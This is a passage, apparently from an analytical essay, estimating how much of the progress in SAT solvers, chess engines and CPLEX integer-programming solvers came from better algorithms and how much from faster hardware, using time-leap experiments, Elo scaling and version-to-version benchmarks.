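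Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp solve only three more formulas. One possible reason is that its search was algorithm-limited, so that a formula was either easy for it or hopeless. Fichte and colleagues also ran a set of solvers by Donald Knuth on the same machines, and the results support this kind of explanation for the still older DPLL method. Knuth wrote all the solvers in one style, without hardware tricks, so the differences between them come mostly from the method. His DPLL solver solved six formulas on the old machine and four on the new one, while his CDCL solver solved 31 and 98. Clause learning therefore seems to have moved SAT solving towards the compute-limited end of the scale. Simplifying the formulas first can do this too. With Knuth's simplifying program, the DPLL solver solved four formulas on the old machine and 45 on the new one.

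### Turning solved formulas into compute

The difference of 33 is a count of formulas, not an algorithmic gain in the sense of a ratio between two amounts of compute. Such counts depend on which formulas the experimenters chose. If they had added 100 that only a new solver on a new machine could finish, the joint gain would have risen from 122 to 222 with the same programs and computers.

The table does allow a lower limit, though. Let the result P be solving 106 of the 200 formulas, and let s be the number of operations that a machine carries out per second. Glucose reached P within 900 seconds on the 1999 machine. No old solver reached it within 900 seconds on the 2019 machine, where Siege did best with 93. So

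$$G(106) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(106)}{C_{\text{new}}(106)} > \frac{900 \times s_{2019}}{900 \times s_{1999}} = \frac{s_{2019}}{s_{1999}}$$

Better software helped more than faster hardware. The machines' clock speeds differ by a factor of 6.4, and the modern processor also does more per clock cycle, so the true speed ratio must be higher. The experiment gives no upper limit on the gain from software, because nobody ran the old solvers long enough to see when, if ever, they would solve 106 instances. When the results of the three solvers on each side are pooled, both sides solve 124 instances, so the gains from software and hardware are roughly equal by that measure.

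Results from the latest annual SAT Competition show that the number of formulas solved can rise very little even with much more compute. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report from the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, gives the winning scores. The best sequential solver finished 276 formulas in up to 5,000 seconds each. Mallob finished 300 with 32 cores and 1,000 seconds, which is 6.4 times as much processor time. It finished 301 with 800 cores and 200 seconds, which is five times as much processor time as the 32-core run. Some of the extra time is wasted because cores duplicate each other's work, and the machines differed. Still, the same fivefold increase might have added dozens of formulas on an easier set.

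### The wrong answers

Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct, and *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) called their experiment "bogus" for this reason. In one case zChaff reported a formula satisfiable within a tenth of a second, without making any guesses. Grasp gave the same answer, but the other solvers found that the formula has no solution. Biere and colleagues counted nine such discrepancies for the old solvers on the new machine, excluding formulas that only zChaff reported solving. They argued that a corrected count would make the new solvers look much better, and reported that Fichte and colleagues had promised to address the problem in an extended version.

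Armin Biere wrote CaDiCaL, so he has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. False claims of satisfiability are also the easiest to catch, since checking them only requires putting the proposed values into the formula.

The errors probably don't change the main pattern. If nine of Grasp's 73 answers on the old machine were wrong and all 93 of Siege's on the new machine were right, the separate gains would sum to 71 and the joint gain would be 131. That would still leave 60 formulas that needed both changes.

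Grasp's own figures are more doubtful. A program that immediately gives a wrong answer will do so on any machine, so false answers may partly explain why Grasp's results changed so little between machines. Grasp also solved three more formulas than zChaff in the time-leap experiment, but I would not rely much on that lead. *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, a later talk by Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), gives full tables for the SAT Museum. In those tables, a repaired version of Grasp solved only 35 of 300 formulas from the 2011 competition, while Chaff solved 103, with more than five times as long for each formula as in the time-leap experiment. The comparison is loose because the formulas and the versions of Grasp were different.

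### The jump from Posit to Grasp

Running times on individual formulas give a direct estimate of the gain from a single paper. Grace reproduced a table by Marques-Silva, who co-wrote Grasp. The table includes Posit, a DPLL solver from 1994. Times are in seconds, and each solver had a limit of 1,800 seconds.

| Formula | Posit (1994) | Grasp (1996) | Chaff (2003 version) | Gain, Posit to Grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
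| ssa2670-136 | 13.57 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 62 |
| bf1355-638 | 310.93 | 0.02 | 0.02 | about 15,500 |
| design_3 | over 1,800 | 3.93 | 0.18 | over 450 |
| design_1 | over 1,800 | 34.55 | 0.35 | over 50 |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 17.47 | unknown |
| fifo8_300 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 348.5 | unknown |

All three of these solvers failed on three more formulas. So the same pair of programs gives a gain of 62 on one formula and 15,500 on another. On five of the nine formulas, Grasp ran out of time, as Posit had.

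Grace warns that Marques-Silva's examples were meant to illustrate fast progress, and that it is unclear whether he ran the old solvers on old or new hardware. The hardware matters little for the largest gain, because two years of faster processors would explain a factor of two or three at most. The selection of examples matters much more, because someone looking for impressive ones will find the formulas on which clause learning works best. A 15,500-fold gain on one of those formulas doesn't show how large the gain is on a typical one.

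Competition results are a better guide to typical progress, because the organisers choose the formulas before anyone knows how the solvers will do. Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011. On average the time fell by 35% over two years, or about 19% a year. At that rate, a 15,500-fold speedup would take 45 years.

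Progress was uneven even over this short period. The annual reduction was 13% between 2007 and 2009 and 36% between 2009 and 2011, when the organisers also changed the processors slightly. Some problems took two to ten times longer in the later contest. Harder problems improved faster:

| Best time in the earlier contest | Reduction in time per year |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 14% |
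| Over 100 seconds | 24% |

This looks like another scale-dependent gain, and any estimate of r (the return to research effort) for SAT will depend on which of these problems the solvers are timed on.

Grace's averages leave out problems that no solver finished in one of the two contests, so they would not count a jump like the one on design_3, from running out of time to an answer in four seconds. Her method of weighting the problems also tends to understate progress. The true average for 2007 to 2011 may well exceed 19% a year. Marques-Silva's examples, by contrast, exaggerate the gains of the 1990s.

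### Thirty years of winners on one machine

Marques-Silva and Sakallah have both claimed in talks that SAT solving has had no major performance breakthrough for nearly two decades. Biere and colleagues built the SAT Museum to test this. They collected past competition winners and historically important solvers such as Grasp and Chaff, and wrote nearly 10,000 lines of corrections so the old programs would run properly. They then ran all the solvers on processors from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula. The solvers gave no conflicting answers on the six sets of formulas tested first.

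| Solver | 2002 set (100 formulas) | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | 2 | 19 | 14 |
| Grasp (1997 version) | 3 | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 32 | 103 | 47 |
| MiniSat (2005) | 61 | 153 | 135 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 67 | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose (2012) | 71 | 213 | 201 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 74 | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat (2020) | 80 | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | 80 | 249 | 281 |

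Newer solvers do better on all three sets. All the solvers ran on the same machine, so the improvement comes from software. Progress is mostly slow from year to year, with a larger jump every three to five years. One jump came around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. Another came between 2016 and 2020, and Biere and colleagues attribute it to a combination of techniques, including local search, which starts with a guess for every variable and corrects the guesses a little at a time.

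In the later tables from the talk, Posit solved more formulas than Grasp in six of the seven sets tested, including 24 against 7 in the 2022 set. These numbers are small, and modern formulas are much larger than those Grasp was designed for. Still, Grasp was usually no better than Posit on a broad sample, even though it was 15,500 times as fast on a chosen formula. The broad improvement came with Chaff, which solved 32 formulas in the 2002 set, where Grasp solved three. Clause learning was the larger idea, but it seems to have needed Chaff's faster bookkeeping before it helped on a broad range of formulas, so both publications, five years apart, deserve credit for the gain.

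The SAT Museum lists reasons for caution about its own results. Everyone who wrote it has entered or organised the competitions, so evidence of progress serves their interests. Developers also tune new solvers on the formulas of past contests. The 2022 winner's developers, for example, had access to the 2021 formulas but not the 2022 ones. Tuning can't easily explain progress on every set from 2002 onwards, but the choice of formulas does affect the ranking. On the 2023 set, CaDiCaL from 2019 solved 256 formulas, while the winners of 2020, 2021 and 2022 solved between 220 and 232.

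Progress in SAT solvers may also fail to carry over to other uses. Biere and colleagues cite a study by Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva that used solvers inside programs for a related optimisation problem. Competition winners from 2016 to 2020 did no better there than the old MiniSat, except on two families of problems.

### Solvers that language models write or tune

Recent competition winners have mostly been modified versions of earlier winners. According to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a new version of Kissat won every category of the main track in 2024, ahead of solvers descended from older versions of Kissat. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) again lists Kissat variants in the top three places, with 327, 321 and 317 of 400 formulas solved. The 2026 winner solved 276, but the formulas change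 every year, so the lower total doesn't indicate a decline. The SAT Competition rules for 2026 required each team in the main track to contribute 20 new formulas.

The organisers rank solvers by a score called PAR-2, which is the average running time, counting each unsolved formula as twice the time limit. In 2025 the winner's score was about 7% better than the runner-up's.

Developers have begun to use large language models for this kind of modification. In *SolSearch* (2025), Sheng and Huang had a model repeatedly rewrite parts of a solver and keep what worked. They improved the PAR-2 score of Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, by 11%, but called the results preliminary. In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), Sun, Ye and colleagues restructured a solver so that a model could rewrite its separate rules of thumb, such as how to choose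 the next variable. They reported performance 40% better than their starting solver and 30% better than the best existing ones. Their test problems included competition formulas from 2023 and 2024 and industrial problems from chip design.

If a 30% gain held up on formulas that someone else had chosen, it would be very large compared with the 7% that separated first and second place in 2025. A related system, AutoSAT, had more mixed results. Sun and co-authors found that it beat MiniSat on 12 of 19 datasets but beat Kissat on only four.

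*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) makes the most ambitious claim. It describes SATLUTION, a system whose language-model agents plan and write changes to a solver's entire code rather than to selected rules. The agents started from five solvers in the 2024 competition and used only that year's formulas for feedback. The developers report that several of the resulting solvers outperform the winners of the 2025 competition. If so, the agents matched about a year of human progress or slightly exceeded it.

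The developers measured all of these gains in their own tests. The competition's checks are stricter. In 2025, a solver that declared a formula unsatisfiable had to supply a proof, and if a separate program could not confirm the proof within 45,000 seconds, the formula counted as unsolved. A solver that gave a wrong answer was disqualified. The time-leap experiment had no such safeguard, and even a fast, well-regarded solver can make errors like zChaff's.

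For 2026 the organisers created separate categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers. According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, these solvers follow the same rules as the rest, including the requirement for certificates in the main track, but they compete for their own awards and cannot win the regular prizes. A technique called symmetry breaking helped the regular 2026 winners a great deal. If swapping two variables leaves a formula unchanged, a solver can search one of the two cases and skip the other. The main-track winner combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that finds such symmetries. SAtRes added the same tool to Mallob and solved 300 formulas in the parallel track, against 282 for the runner-up.

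## Chess engines: matches between programs given unequal computing power

The time-leap experiment put no upper limit on the gain from better SAT solvers. The gain is easier to measure in chess, because an experimenter can play an old engine against a new one on the same machine and give one of them more time per move until the scores are even. The ratio between their times is the algorithmic gain at that level of play.

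### Alpha-beta pruning

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a chess position offers about 35 to 38 moves on average. With 35, an engine that looks eight moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately) has to consider 35<sup>8</sup>, or about 2.25 trillion, final positions. It scores each one with an evaluation function, which for decades was a handwritten formula that added up the value of the pieces and adjusted for factors such as king safety. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move.

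Alpha-beta pruning finds the same answer while examining far fewer positions. Suppose the engine has found that move A leads to a score of 3 against the best replies. It then starts on move B, and the first reply leads to a score of 1. Move B is therefore worth at most 1, since the opponent could choose that reply. The engine can drop B without examining the other 34 replies, because none of them could make B better than A.

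The saving depends on the order in which the engine tries moves, and it is greatest when the best move always comes first. One good reply is enough to reject a bad move, so the engine often needs to look at one move instead of 35. With b moves per position and an even depth d, the number of final positions falls from b<sup>d</sup> to

$$2b^{d/2} - 1$$

| Depth | All final positions | Alpha-beta, ideal order | Gain |
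|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 | about 610 |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 3 million | 750,000 |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3.7 billion | 920 million |

Several researchers independently invented alpha-beta pruning in the 1950s and early 1960s. Their machines could search only a few levels deep, so at first it cut the number of positions searched by a factor of hundreds at best. Like the gain from the fast Fourier transform, this gain grew as computers became faster. In theory it passes 20 orders of magnitude at a depth of 27, but no chess program has ever achieved that, because even with perfect ordering a search that deep would take 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> positions.

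Alpha-beta lets an engine search up to twice as deep with the same compute. Each extra level then takes about √35, or 5.9, times as much compute. This is close to an estimate that Grace took from a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn, who thought a sixfold increase in speed would add one level.

Later engines also skip moves that look unpromising. According to Stockfish's *Useful data*, a collection of the project's test results, version 10 examined 121 billion positions to reach depth 49 from the starting position, while version 17 examined 357 million, or 338 times fewer. The two searches don't produce the same result, so this isn't a 338-fold algorithmic gain. Alpha-beta skips only moves that can't change the result, but these shortcuts may miss a good move, and newer versions skip more moves at each level. The only way to tell whether the extra depth makes up for the missed moves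 is to play games.

### What a doubling of compute is worth

If one player has a rating d points above another, the Elo system predicts that the stronger player will score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. To turn a lead into compute, one has to know how many points an engine gains when its compute doubles.

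In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played copies of his program Belle against each other at different search depths. Grace reports that each extra level of depth added about 200 Elo points between 1,400 and 2,000 Elo, and less above that. If each level takes six times as much compute, 200 points per level is about 77 points per doubling of compute.

Hippke, the forum user who had already done half of Christiano's experiment, published more detailed figures in July 2021 in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He used Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a handwritten evaluation function. It had a rating of 3,302 Elo on CCRL, a volunteer rating list, when run on a machine where it could examine about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke played this engine against a copy with half the time, then that copy against one with a quarter of the time, and so on through 12 halvings.

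| Positions per move | Elo, from slowest to fastest | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1,903 to 2,802 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2,802 to 3,205 | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | 24 |

Other engines show the same decline. In Hippke's data, Houdini 3 gains about 300 points per doubling at very low compute, but only 79 at four million positions per move. In the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Komodo gained 107 points when its time per move rose from half a second to one second, and 81 when it rose from two seconds to four. The gains shrink partly because strong engines draw more often, which leaves the better player fewer chances to win. A participant in another thread, *Doubling of time control*, extrapolated from Komodo's results that extra time would stop helping at about 3,700 to 3,800 Elo, where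 Komodo would draw every game against a copy of itself.

Hippke's figure of 24 points at the top of the range is probably too low. Stockfish's developers gave one copy of their engine eight times as long as another in games of one minute per side, and it finished 218 points ahead, or 73 per doubling. Over roughly the same range of positions per move, an eightfold increase gained only 62 points in Hippke's test. His matches in that range had 100 games each, so each result has a margin of error of about 40 points. His published command also didn't specify a set of starting positions, so his engines may have played many similar games that ended in draws. Returns still diminish in the Stockfish project's tests, where the results imply about 131 points per doubling in ten-second games, compared with 73 in the one-minute games.

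### A modern engine at 1990s speeds

Hippke first asked how much earlier computers could have beaten the best human if programmers had known then what they know now. In 1997 the world champion Garry Kasparov, rated about 2,860, lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer. In his first test, in 2020, Hippke slowed Stockfish 8 to the speed of a good home computer from 1997, and it played at about 3,000 Elo. He estimated that it would have matched Kasparov on a 100-megahertz 486 processor, which was available in 1994. Engines on ordinary personal computers only reached Kasparov's level around 2006.

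The 2021 version of the test used the same engine but moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Hippke had first matched computers to years by general processing speed, and now used published measurements of how many positions Stockfish examined per second. The date is still uncertain. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 examined 6,200 positions a second, or 140,000 per move at CCRL's pace of 22.5 seconds per move. In Hippke's results, that corresponds to about 2,980 Elo, which would move the date earlier than 1997. He accepted an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years. Ratings from human tournaments and from engine lists also come from separate groups of players, so a statement that an engine reached Kasparov's level is only approximate.

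Differences in memory and stored endgames have little effect on the results. In Stockfish's tests of version 15.1, cutting the table that stores positions from 64 megabytes to one lowered its rating by 48 points in one-minute games, less than the gain from doubling its time. Stored solutions for endgames with up to six pieces added about 14 to 17 points for versions 6 to 11 and three for version 15. A larger omission is that Hippke ran Stockfish essentially unchanged. He guessed that adapting it to older machines might make it several times as efficient.

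### An old engine on modern hardware

The other half of Christiano's experiment, running an old engine on new hardware, was harder. Hippke and Christiano both wanted to use Fritz, but versions before 2001 could not communicate with modern testing software. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke instead used Rebel 6.0, another leading engine of the 1990s, which its author had since adapted to do so. Rebel lost all 1,000 games it played against a modern Stockfish on the same computer.

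Rebel lost every game on modern hardware, so the match gives only an upper limit on its rating. On a 90-megahertz Pentium, it was rated 2,415, which is 1,129 points below Stockfish 13. Hippke expected a gap of that size to produce one draw in 2,199 games, but the Elo formula implies one in about 330, or three in the match. The lack of draws suggests that modern hardware hadn't brought Rebel much closer to Stockfish. I wouldn't rely much on the formula at such an extreme, especially as Rebel had to play through an adapter that slowed it down. Hippke was on holiday without a powerful computer and asked others to continue the test.

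In one experiment, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, a good home processor became about eight times faster, going from 10 million to 78 million positions per second. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. The two engines are 379 Elo points apart on the CCRL rating list, and eight times the compute closed 189 of those points, or half. The gap was 631 points in the Stockfish team's own matches, because matches between versions of one engine exaggerate the difference. On that scale, hardware closed only 30% of the gap.

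Hippke had guessed at the split before running this test, in the discussion under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He credited better algorithms with 700 points over eight years and a 400-fold increase in compute with 375, at 70 points per doubling, which he rounded to 70% algorithms and 30% compute. But a 400-fold increase is 8.6 doublings, which would be worth 605 points and reduce the share from algorithms to 54%. He probably meant 40-fold, which gives about 375 points and is the increase eight years would bring if compute doubled every 18 months. The share from algorithms is then 65%, before correcting for the exaggeration in Stockfish's matches against itself.

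### Christiano's reading of the results

Hippke later made graphs comparing the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer championship with Stockfish 8, which has no neural network. Christiano concluded that Stockfish 8 could have won in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. Measured by what it took to win in 1995, software had therefore contributed several times less than hardware. But software looks far more important if the goal is to match 2015 engines, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance."

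Both statements can be true because the two engines gain different amounts from extra compute. Suppose an old engine needs 50 times Stockfish 8's compute to play at 2,400 Elo. On Hippke's figures, Stockfish 8 needs roughly 1,000 times as much compute to climb from there to 3,300. If the old engine gained 70 points from every doubling, it would need about 7,400 times as much for the same climb, and the algorithmic gain at 3,300 would be 50 × 7,400 / 1,000, or 370. If it gained 40 points per doubling, it would need about six million times as much, and the algorithmic gain would be around 300,000. If it stopped improving before 3,300, no amount of compute would be enough. Lowering the old engine's gain per doubling from 70 points to 40 therefore multiplies the estimate by about 800, and Hippke's 1,000 games against Rebel did not measure that gain per doubling.

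For a fixed stock of chips, the relevant factor is 50, which is an improvement of about 22% a year over 20 years. The factor would be much higher in a comparison with Deep Blue, which used far more compute than Fritz.

One person ran these swap experiments and made the graphs behind the factor of 50, and Christiano discussed the graphs in forum comments without a full published account. Tests by the Stockfish project and Komodo users independently support diminishing returns, but they don't replicate the comparison with a 1995 engine. The factor of 50 remains a rough estimate until someone repeats that comparison with published games and settings.

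### Rating lists

Rating lists cover a longer period, but they combine the effects of hardware and software. Grace found that chess programs had gained around 50 points a year over four decades, with hardware responsible for perhaps half. The Swedish list shows a similar average gain of about 54 points a year, from a dedicated chess computer rated 1,631 in 1984 to a leader rated 3,558 in July 2020.

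Hardware's share of the 50-point annual gain depends heavily on how many points each doubling of compute adds. If compute doubled every two years and each doubling added 77 points, as Thompson's figures suggest, hardware would account for 38 of the 50 points. If each doubling added 50 points, hardware would account for half. Levy and Newborn argued that between 1978 and 1989, each extra level of search from faster hardware raised the best ratings by 200 points. Grace found this implausible because it would leave almost no software progress in those years. She had direct evidence of software progress from a later period. On equivalent hardware, the 2006 version of the Rybka engine rated about 200 points below a later version.

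The one large break in the records came in 2008, when the top rating on the Swedish list rose by about four years' worth of progress more than the earlier trend predicted, according to AI Impacts. The list had just moved to a new computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. But a new version of Rybka, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Hippke dismissed the jump as a peculiarity of the Swedish list, but Grace found large jumps at around the same time on two other lists that had not changed their hardware. A real advance in software therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain because the lists changed how they calculated ratings. At 73 points per doubling of compute, even a 200-point jump is equivalent to only about seven times the compute.

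### Neural evaluation

The best candidate for a later breakthrough is the change from handwritten evaluation to neural networks. Yu Nasu developed the efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. It scores a position from the placement of its pieces. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can adjust its earlier calculation instead of starting again. In a later version of Stockfish, switching off this shortcut reduced the speed from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions a second and lowered the engine's rating by 68 points.

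The Stockfish team added the network to the engine's code on August 6, 2020, and kept alpha-beta search. The engine then examined about half as many positions per second, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, but was at least 80 points stronger. Version 12, released the following month, was the first with the network. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which tests versions on one fixed computer, rates it 105 points above version 11 in one-minute games. At 73 points per doubling of compute, that lead is equivalent to about 2.7 times the compute. In Stockfish's own five-second games, the lead was 174 to 217 points, depending on the openings. A 20% time advantage was worth about 40 points in those games, so this lead is also equivalent to between two and three times the compute.

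Neural evaluation kept improving after its introduction. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of the project's documentation, says that the handwritten evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the neural one by the time the developers removed it in August 2023. That difference is equivalent to at least ten times the compute. It resulted from three years of further work on the networks, so it can't be counted as the gain from a single release.

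AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, departed further from earlier engines. It learned to evaluate positions and choose promising moves by playing against itself, and it replaced alpha-beta with a different kind of search. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* put it just below 3,500 Elo, based on a small and unclearly labelled figure from DeepMind. AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a match, but it ran on chips designed for neural networks while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors, so its lead can't be converted into a ratio of operations. A little over two years later, Stockfish 11, which still used a handwritten evaluation, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost. On ordinary processors, that is about the gain from using four times the compute.

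Neither advance comes near the 750,000-fold gain of alpha-beta at depth eight. That figure overstates the practical gain, because it compares alpha-beta with a complete search that nobody could have used in a game at the time. But even at depth four, alpha-beta's ideal gain of about 600-fold is far larger than the gain from the first neural version of Stockfish. Alpha-beta is a single idea that brought an enormous gain, but it came within roughly the first decade of chess programming, before engines played well.

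The estimate for neural evaluation also leaves out training. The Stockfish developers trained the networks in version 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored with help from Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. At 6,200 positions a second, the 1995 Pentium would have needed about six months to search 100 billion positions with Stockfish 8, and training takes far more work per position. Christiano's rules exclude knowledge that programmers of the time could not have computed, so most of the advantage of neural evaluation would not count as better software for a 1995 machine.

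### Thousands of small patches

Most changes to Stockfish are much smaller. Volunteers' computers play test games between the current version and a copy with one proposed change, or patch. The games continue until a statistical test accepts or rejects the patch, usually after a round of short games and then a round of longer ones.

The forum thread *Stockfish*, which reproduces the project's change log, reports that one patch from May 2025 gained an estimated 3.38 Elo points over 31,648 short games and 1.18 points over 177,720 long ones. A lead of 1.18 points means an expected score of 50.17%, which is too small an advantage to detect in a normal match. Stockfish's developers also found that each 1% increase in speed, with no other change, adds about 1.43 points in long games, so the patch was roughly equivalent to a processor 0.8% faster.

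For version 15, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept about 200. The new version was 36 points stronger than its predecessor, an average of 0.18 points per accepted change. If all 200 had gained 1.18 points, the total would have been 236. Some changes only simplify the code, and some gains probably overlap. Changes that were lucky in their trial games are also more likely to be accepted, so estimates of how much accepted changes gain tend to be too high.

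Ratings of successive versions show how the small changes add up. The Computer Chess Index uses the same processor for all of these:

| Version | Released | Elo, 8-second games | Elo, one-minute games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | 3,032 | 3,279 |
| 9 | February 2018 | 3,083 | 3,289 |
| 10 | November 2018 | 3,129 | 3,322 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3,158 | 3,383 |
| 12 (first with NNUE) | September 2020 | 3,326 | 3,488 |
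| 13 | February 2021 | 3,363 | 3,534 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3,409 | 3,556 |
| 15 | April 2022 | 3,461 | 3,605 |
| 16 | June 2023 | 3,515 | 3,607 |
| 17 | September 2024 | 3,522 | 3,617 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3,553 | 3,627 |

Version 12 is the largest step of the ten releases in both columns and accounts for about 30% of all the progress since 2016. In one-minute games, it was worth roughly 90 patches like the one from May 2025. Stockfish's progress therefore consists mostly of tiny gains, with one much larger gain that was still worth less than two doublings of compute.

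### Engine strength in 2026

Stockfish has continued to improve, though by how much depends on the test. Its developers rate version 18 up to 46 points above version 17, and version 19, also from 2026, up to 44 points above version 18. The Computer Chess Index shows version 18 leading version 17 by 10 points in one-minute games and 31 in eight-second games. In May 2026, CCRL (2026) listed Stockfish 17.1 first in its ranking for fast games, with 3,792 points on eight processor cores.

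Much of the progress no longer shows up in ratings. From version 14 to version 17, a little over three years, Stockfish gained only 61 points in the Computer Chess Index's one-minute games. In the project's own tests, when version 17 had ten seconds per game, version 14 needed about six times as long to play equally well. When version 17 had a minute, the project estimated the factor at 16, extrapolating from tests that gave version 14 at most eight times as long. With eight times as long, version 14 was still 46 points behind in games that began from unbalanced openings.

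In games from those openings with equal time, version 17 led by 165 Elo points at ten seconds and 164 at one minute. This nearly identical lead corresponded to a factor of six in computing power at ten seconds and 16 at one minute, because doubling the computing power helps less in longer games. Those factors amount to improvements of about 76% and 139% a year. Hippke measured a factor of 32 between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 in games of 30 seconds or less, and assumed it would also hold for longer games. These results suggest that it would have been larger in longer games.

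## Linear and integer programming: successive solver versions on the same hardware

Companies have sold linear and integer programming solvers since the 1960s, and some old releases still run. Testers can therefore time successive releases on the same machine, much as the Computer Chess Index does with Stockfish.

### Corners, branches and cuts

A linear program asks for the best value of a weighted sum when the variables have to satisfy linear constraints. Suppose a workshop earns $500 on each bookcase and $400 on each desk. A bookcase takes six hours of work and one sheet of plywood, a desk takes four hours and two sheets, and the workshop has 24 hours and six sheets. With x bookcases and y desks, and profit in hundreds of dollars, the problem is

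$$\text{maximise } 5x + 4y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 6x + 4y \le 24,\quad x + 2y \le 6,\quad x, y \ge 0$$

On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3), and no plan is better than the best corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from corner to corner as long as the next one is better. Starting from (0, 0), it moves to (4, 0), worth 20, and then to (3, 1.5), worth 21. It stops there because the next corner, (0, 3), is worth only 12.

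But the workshop can't sell half a desk, so x and y must be whole numbers. This makes the problem an integer program, and rounding doesn't work. Rounding down gives three bookcases and one desk, worth 19, while four bookcases and no desks are worth 20.

Branch and bound finds the better plan by splitting the problem. Since y can't be 1.5, it must be either at least 2 or at most 1, and the solver treats each case as a new linear program. With y at least 2, the best plan is (2, 2), worth 18. With y at most 1, it is 3⅓ bookcases and one desk, worth about 20.7, so the solver splits that case again. With x at most 3 the best plan is worth 19, and with x at least 4 it is worth 20. This example takes five linear programs. The best value in each linear program is an upper limit for its branch, so the solver can drop any branch whose limit is below the value of the best whole-number plan found so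 far.

A cutting plane is an extra constraint that removes fractional answers but no whole-number ones. Adding an eighth of the first constraint to a quarter of the second gives x + y ≤ 4.5, so x + y can't exceed 4 when x and y are whole numbers. Adding this new constraint removes the corner at (3, 1.5), and the simplex method then goes straight to (4, 0), so two linear programs are enough.

In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (2015), Robert Bixby, who helped create the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, describes a real supply-chain scheduling problem. The 1997 version of CPLEX examined 489,870 branches before it finished. The 2007 version added 215 cuts and examined 12 branches.

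Without one simple rule, a solver can run forever on some models. For example, suppose we want to maximise x + y when 2x + 2y ≤ 1 and both variables can be any whole number, positive or negative. Branch and bound never finishes, because whenever it limits x, y shifts to compensate and the sum stays at 0.5. Dividing the constraint by two before the search gives x + y ≤ 0.5, and since the sum must be a whole number, it can't exceed zero. Bixby found this flaw in a customer's model with only 51 variables, on which a solver had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million branches.

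### Twelve versions of CPLEX

In late 2007 Bixby tested 12 versions of CPLEX, from 1.2 (1991) to 11.0 (2007), on a set of identical computers. He started with a library of 2,791 integer programs from companies and universities, removed easy models, near-duplicates and a few with very hard linear programs, and kept 1,852 (1,892 according to his later article). Each version had 30,000 seconds per model, or a little over eight hours.

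Bixby compared each version with the one before it, on the models that at least one of the two could solve. His *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) reports the overall result and the three largest steps it discusses. The last row of the table is calculated from these figures by division.

| Version | Speed-up over the previous version |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | about 3.1 |
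| 3.0 (1994) | nearly 5.5 |
| 6.5 (1998) | over 10 |
| The other eight new versions | about 1.9 each, on average |

The speed-ups from successive versions multiply to a factor of 29,530, or about 90% a year. Version 6.5 contributed one of these four and a half orders of magnitude. Version 6.0 was the only version that arguably brought no significant improvement.

However, nobody has measured a 29,530-fold speed-up on any set of models. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi compared the first and last versions and found an average speed-up of only 67.9. That figure is probably too low, because version 1.2 solved only 15% of the models within the time limit, against 67% for version 11.0, and a model that the older version would have needed years to solve counted as taking 30,000 seconds. Bixby's figure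 is less affected by the time limit, but it multiplies averages taken over different models. A model that only the latest versions could solve had no influence on the comparisons between early versions. He calls the product a projection, and the data don't show how far it exceeds the gain on a typical model.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) adds that Bixby was head of Gurobi when he presented the analysis and had an incentive to show large gains. It also notes that averaging over many models of varying difficulty makes progress look smoother. Grace's concern about selection applies here too, since she noticed integer programming partly because it had improved so much.

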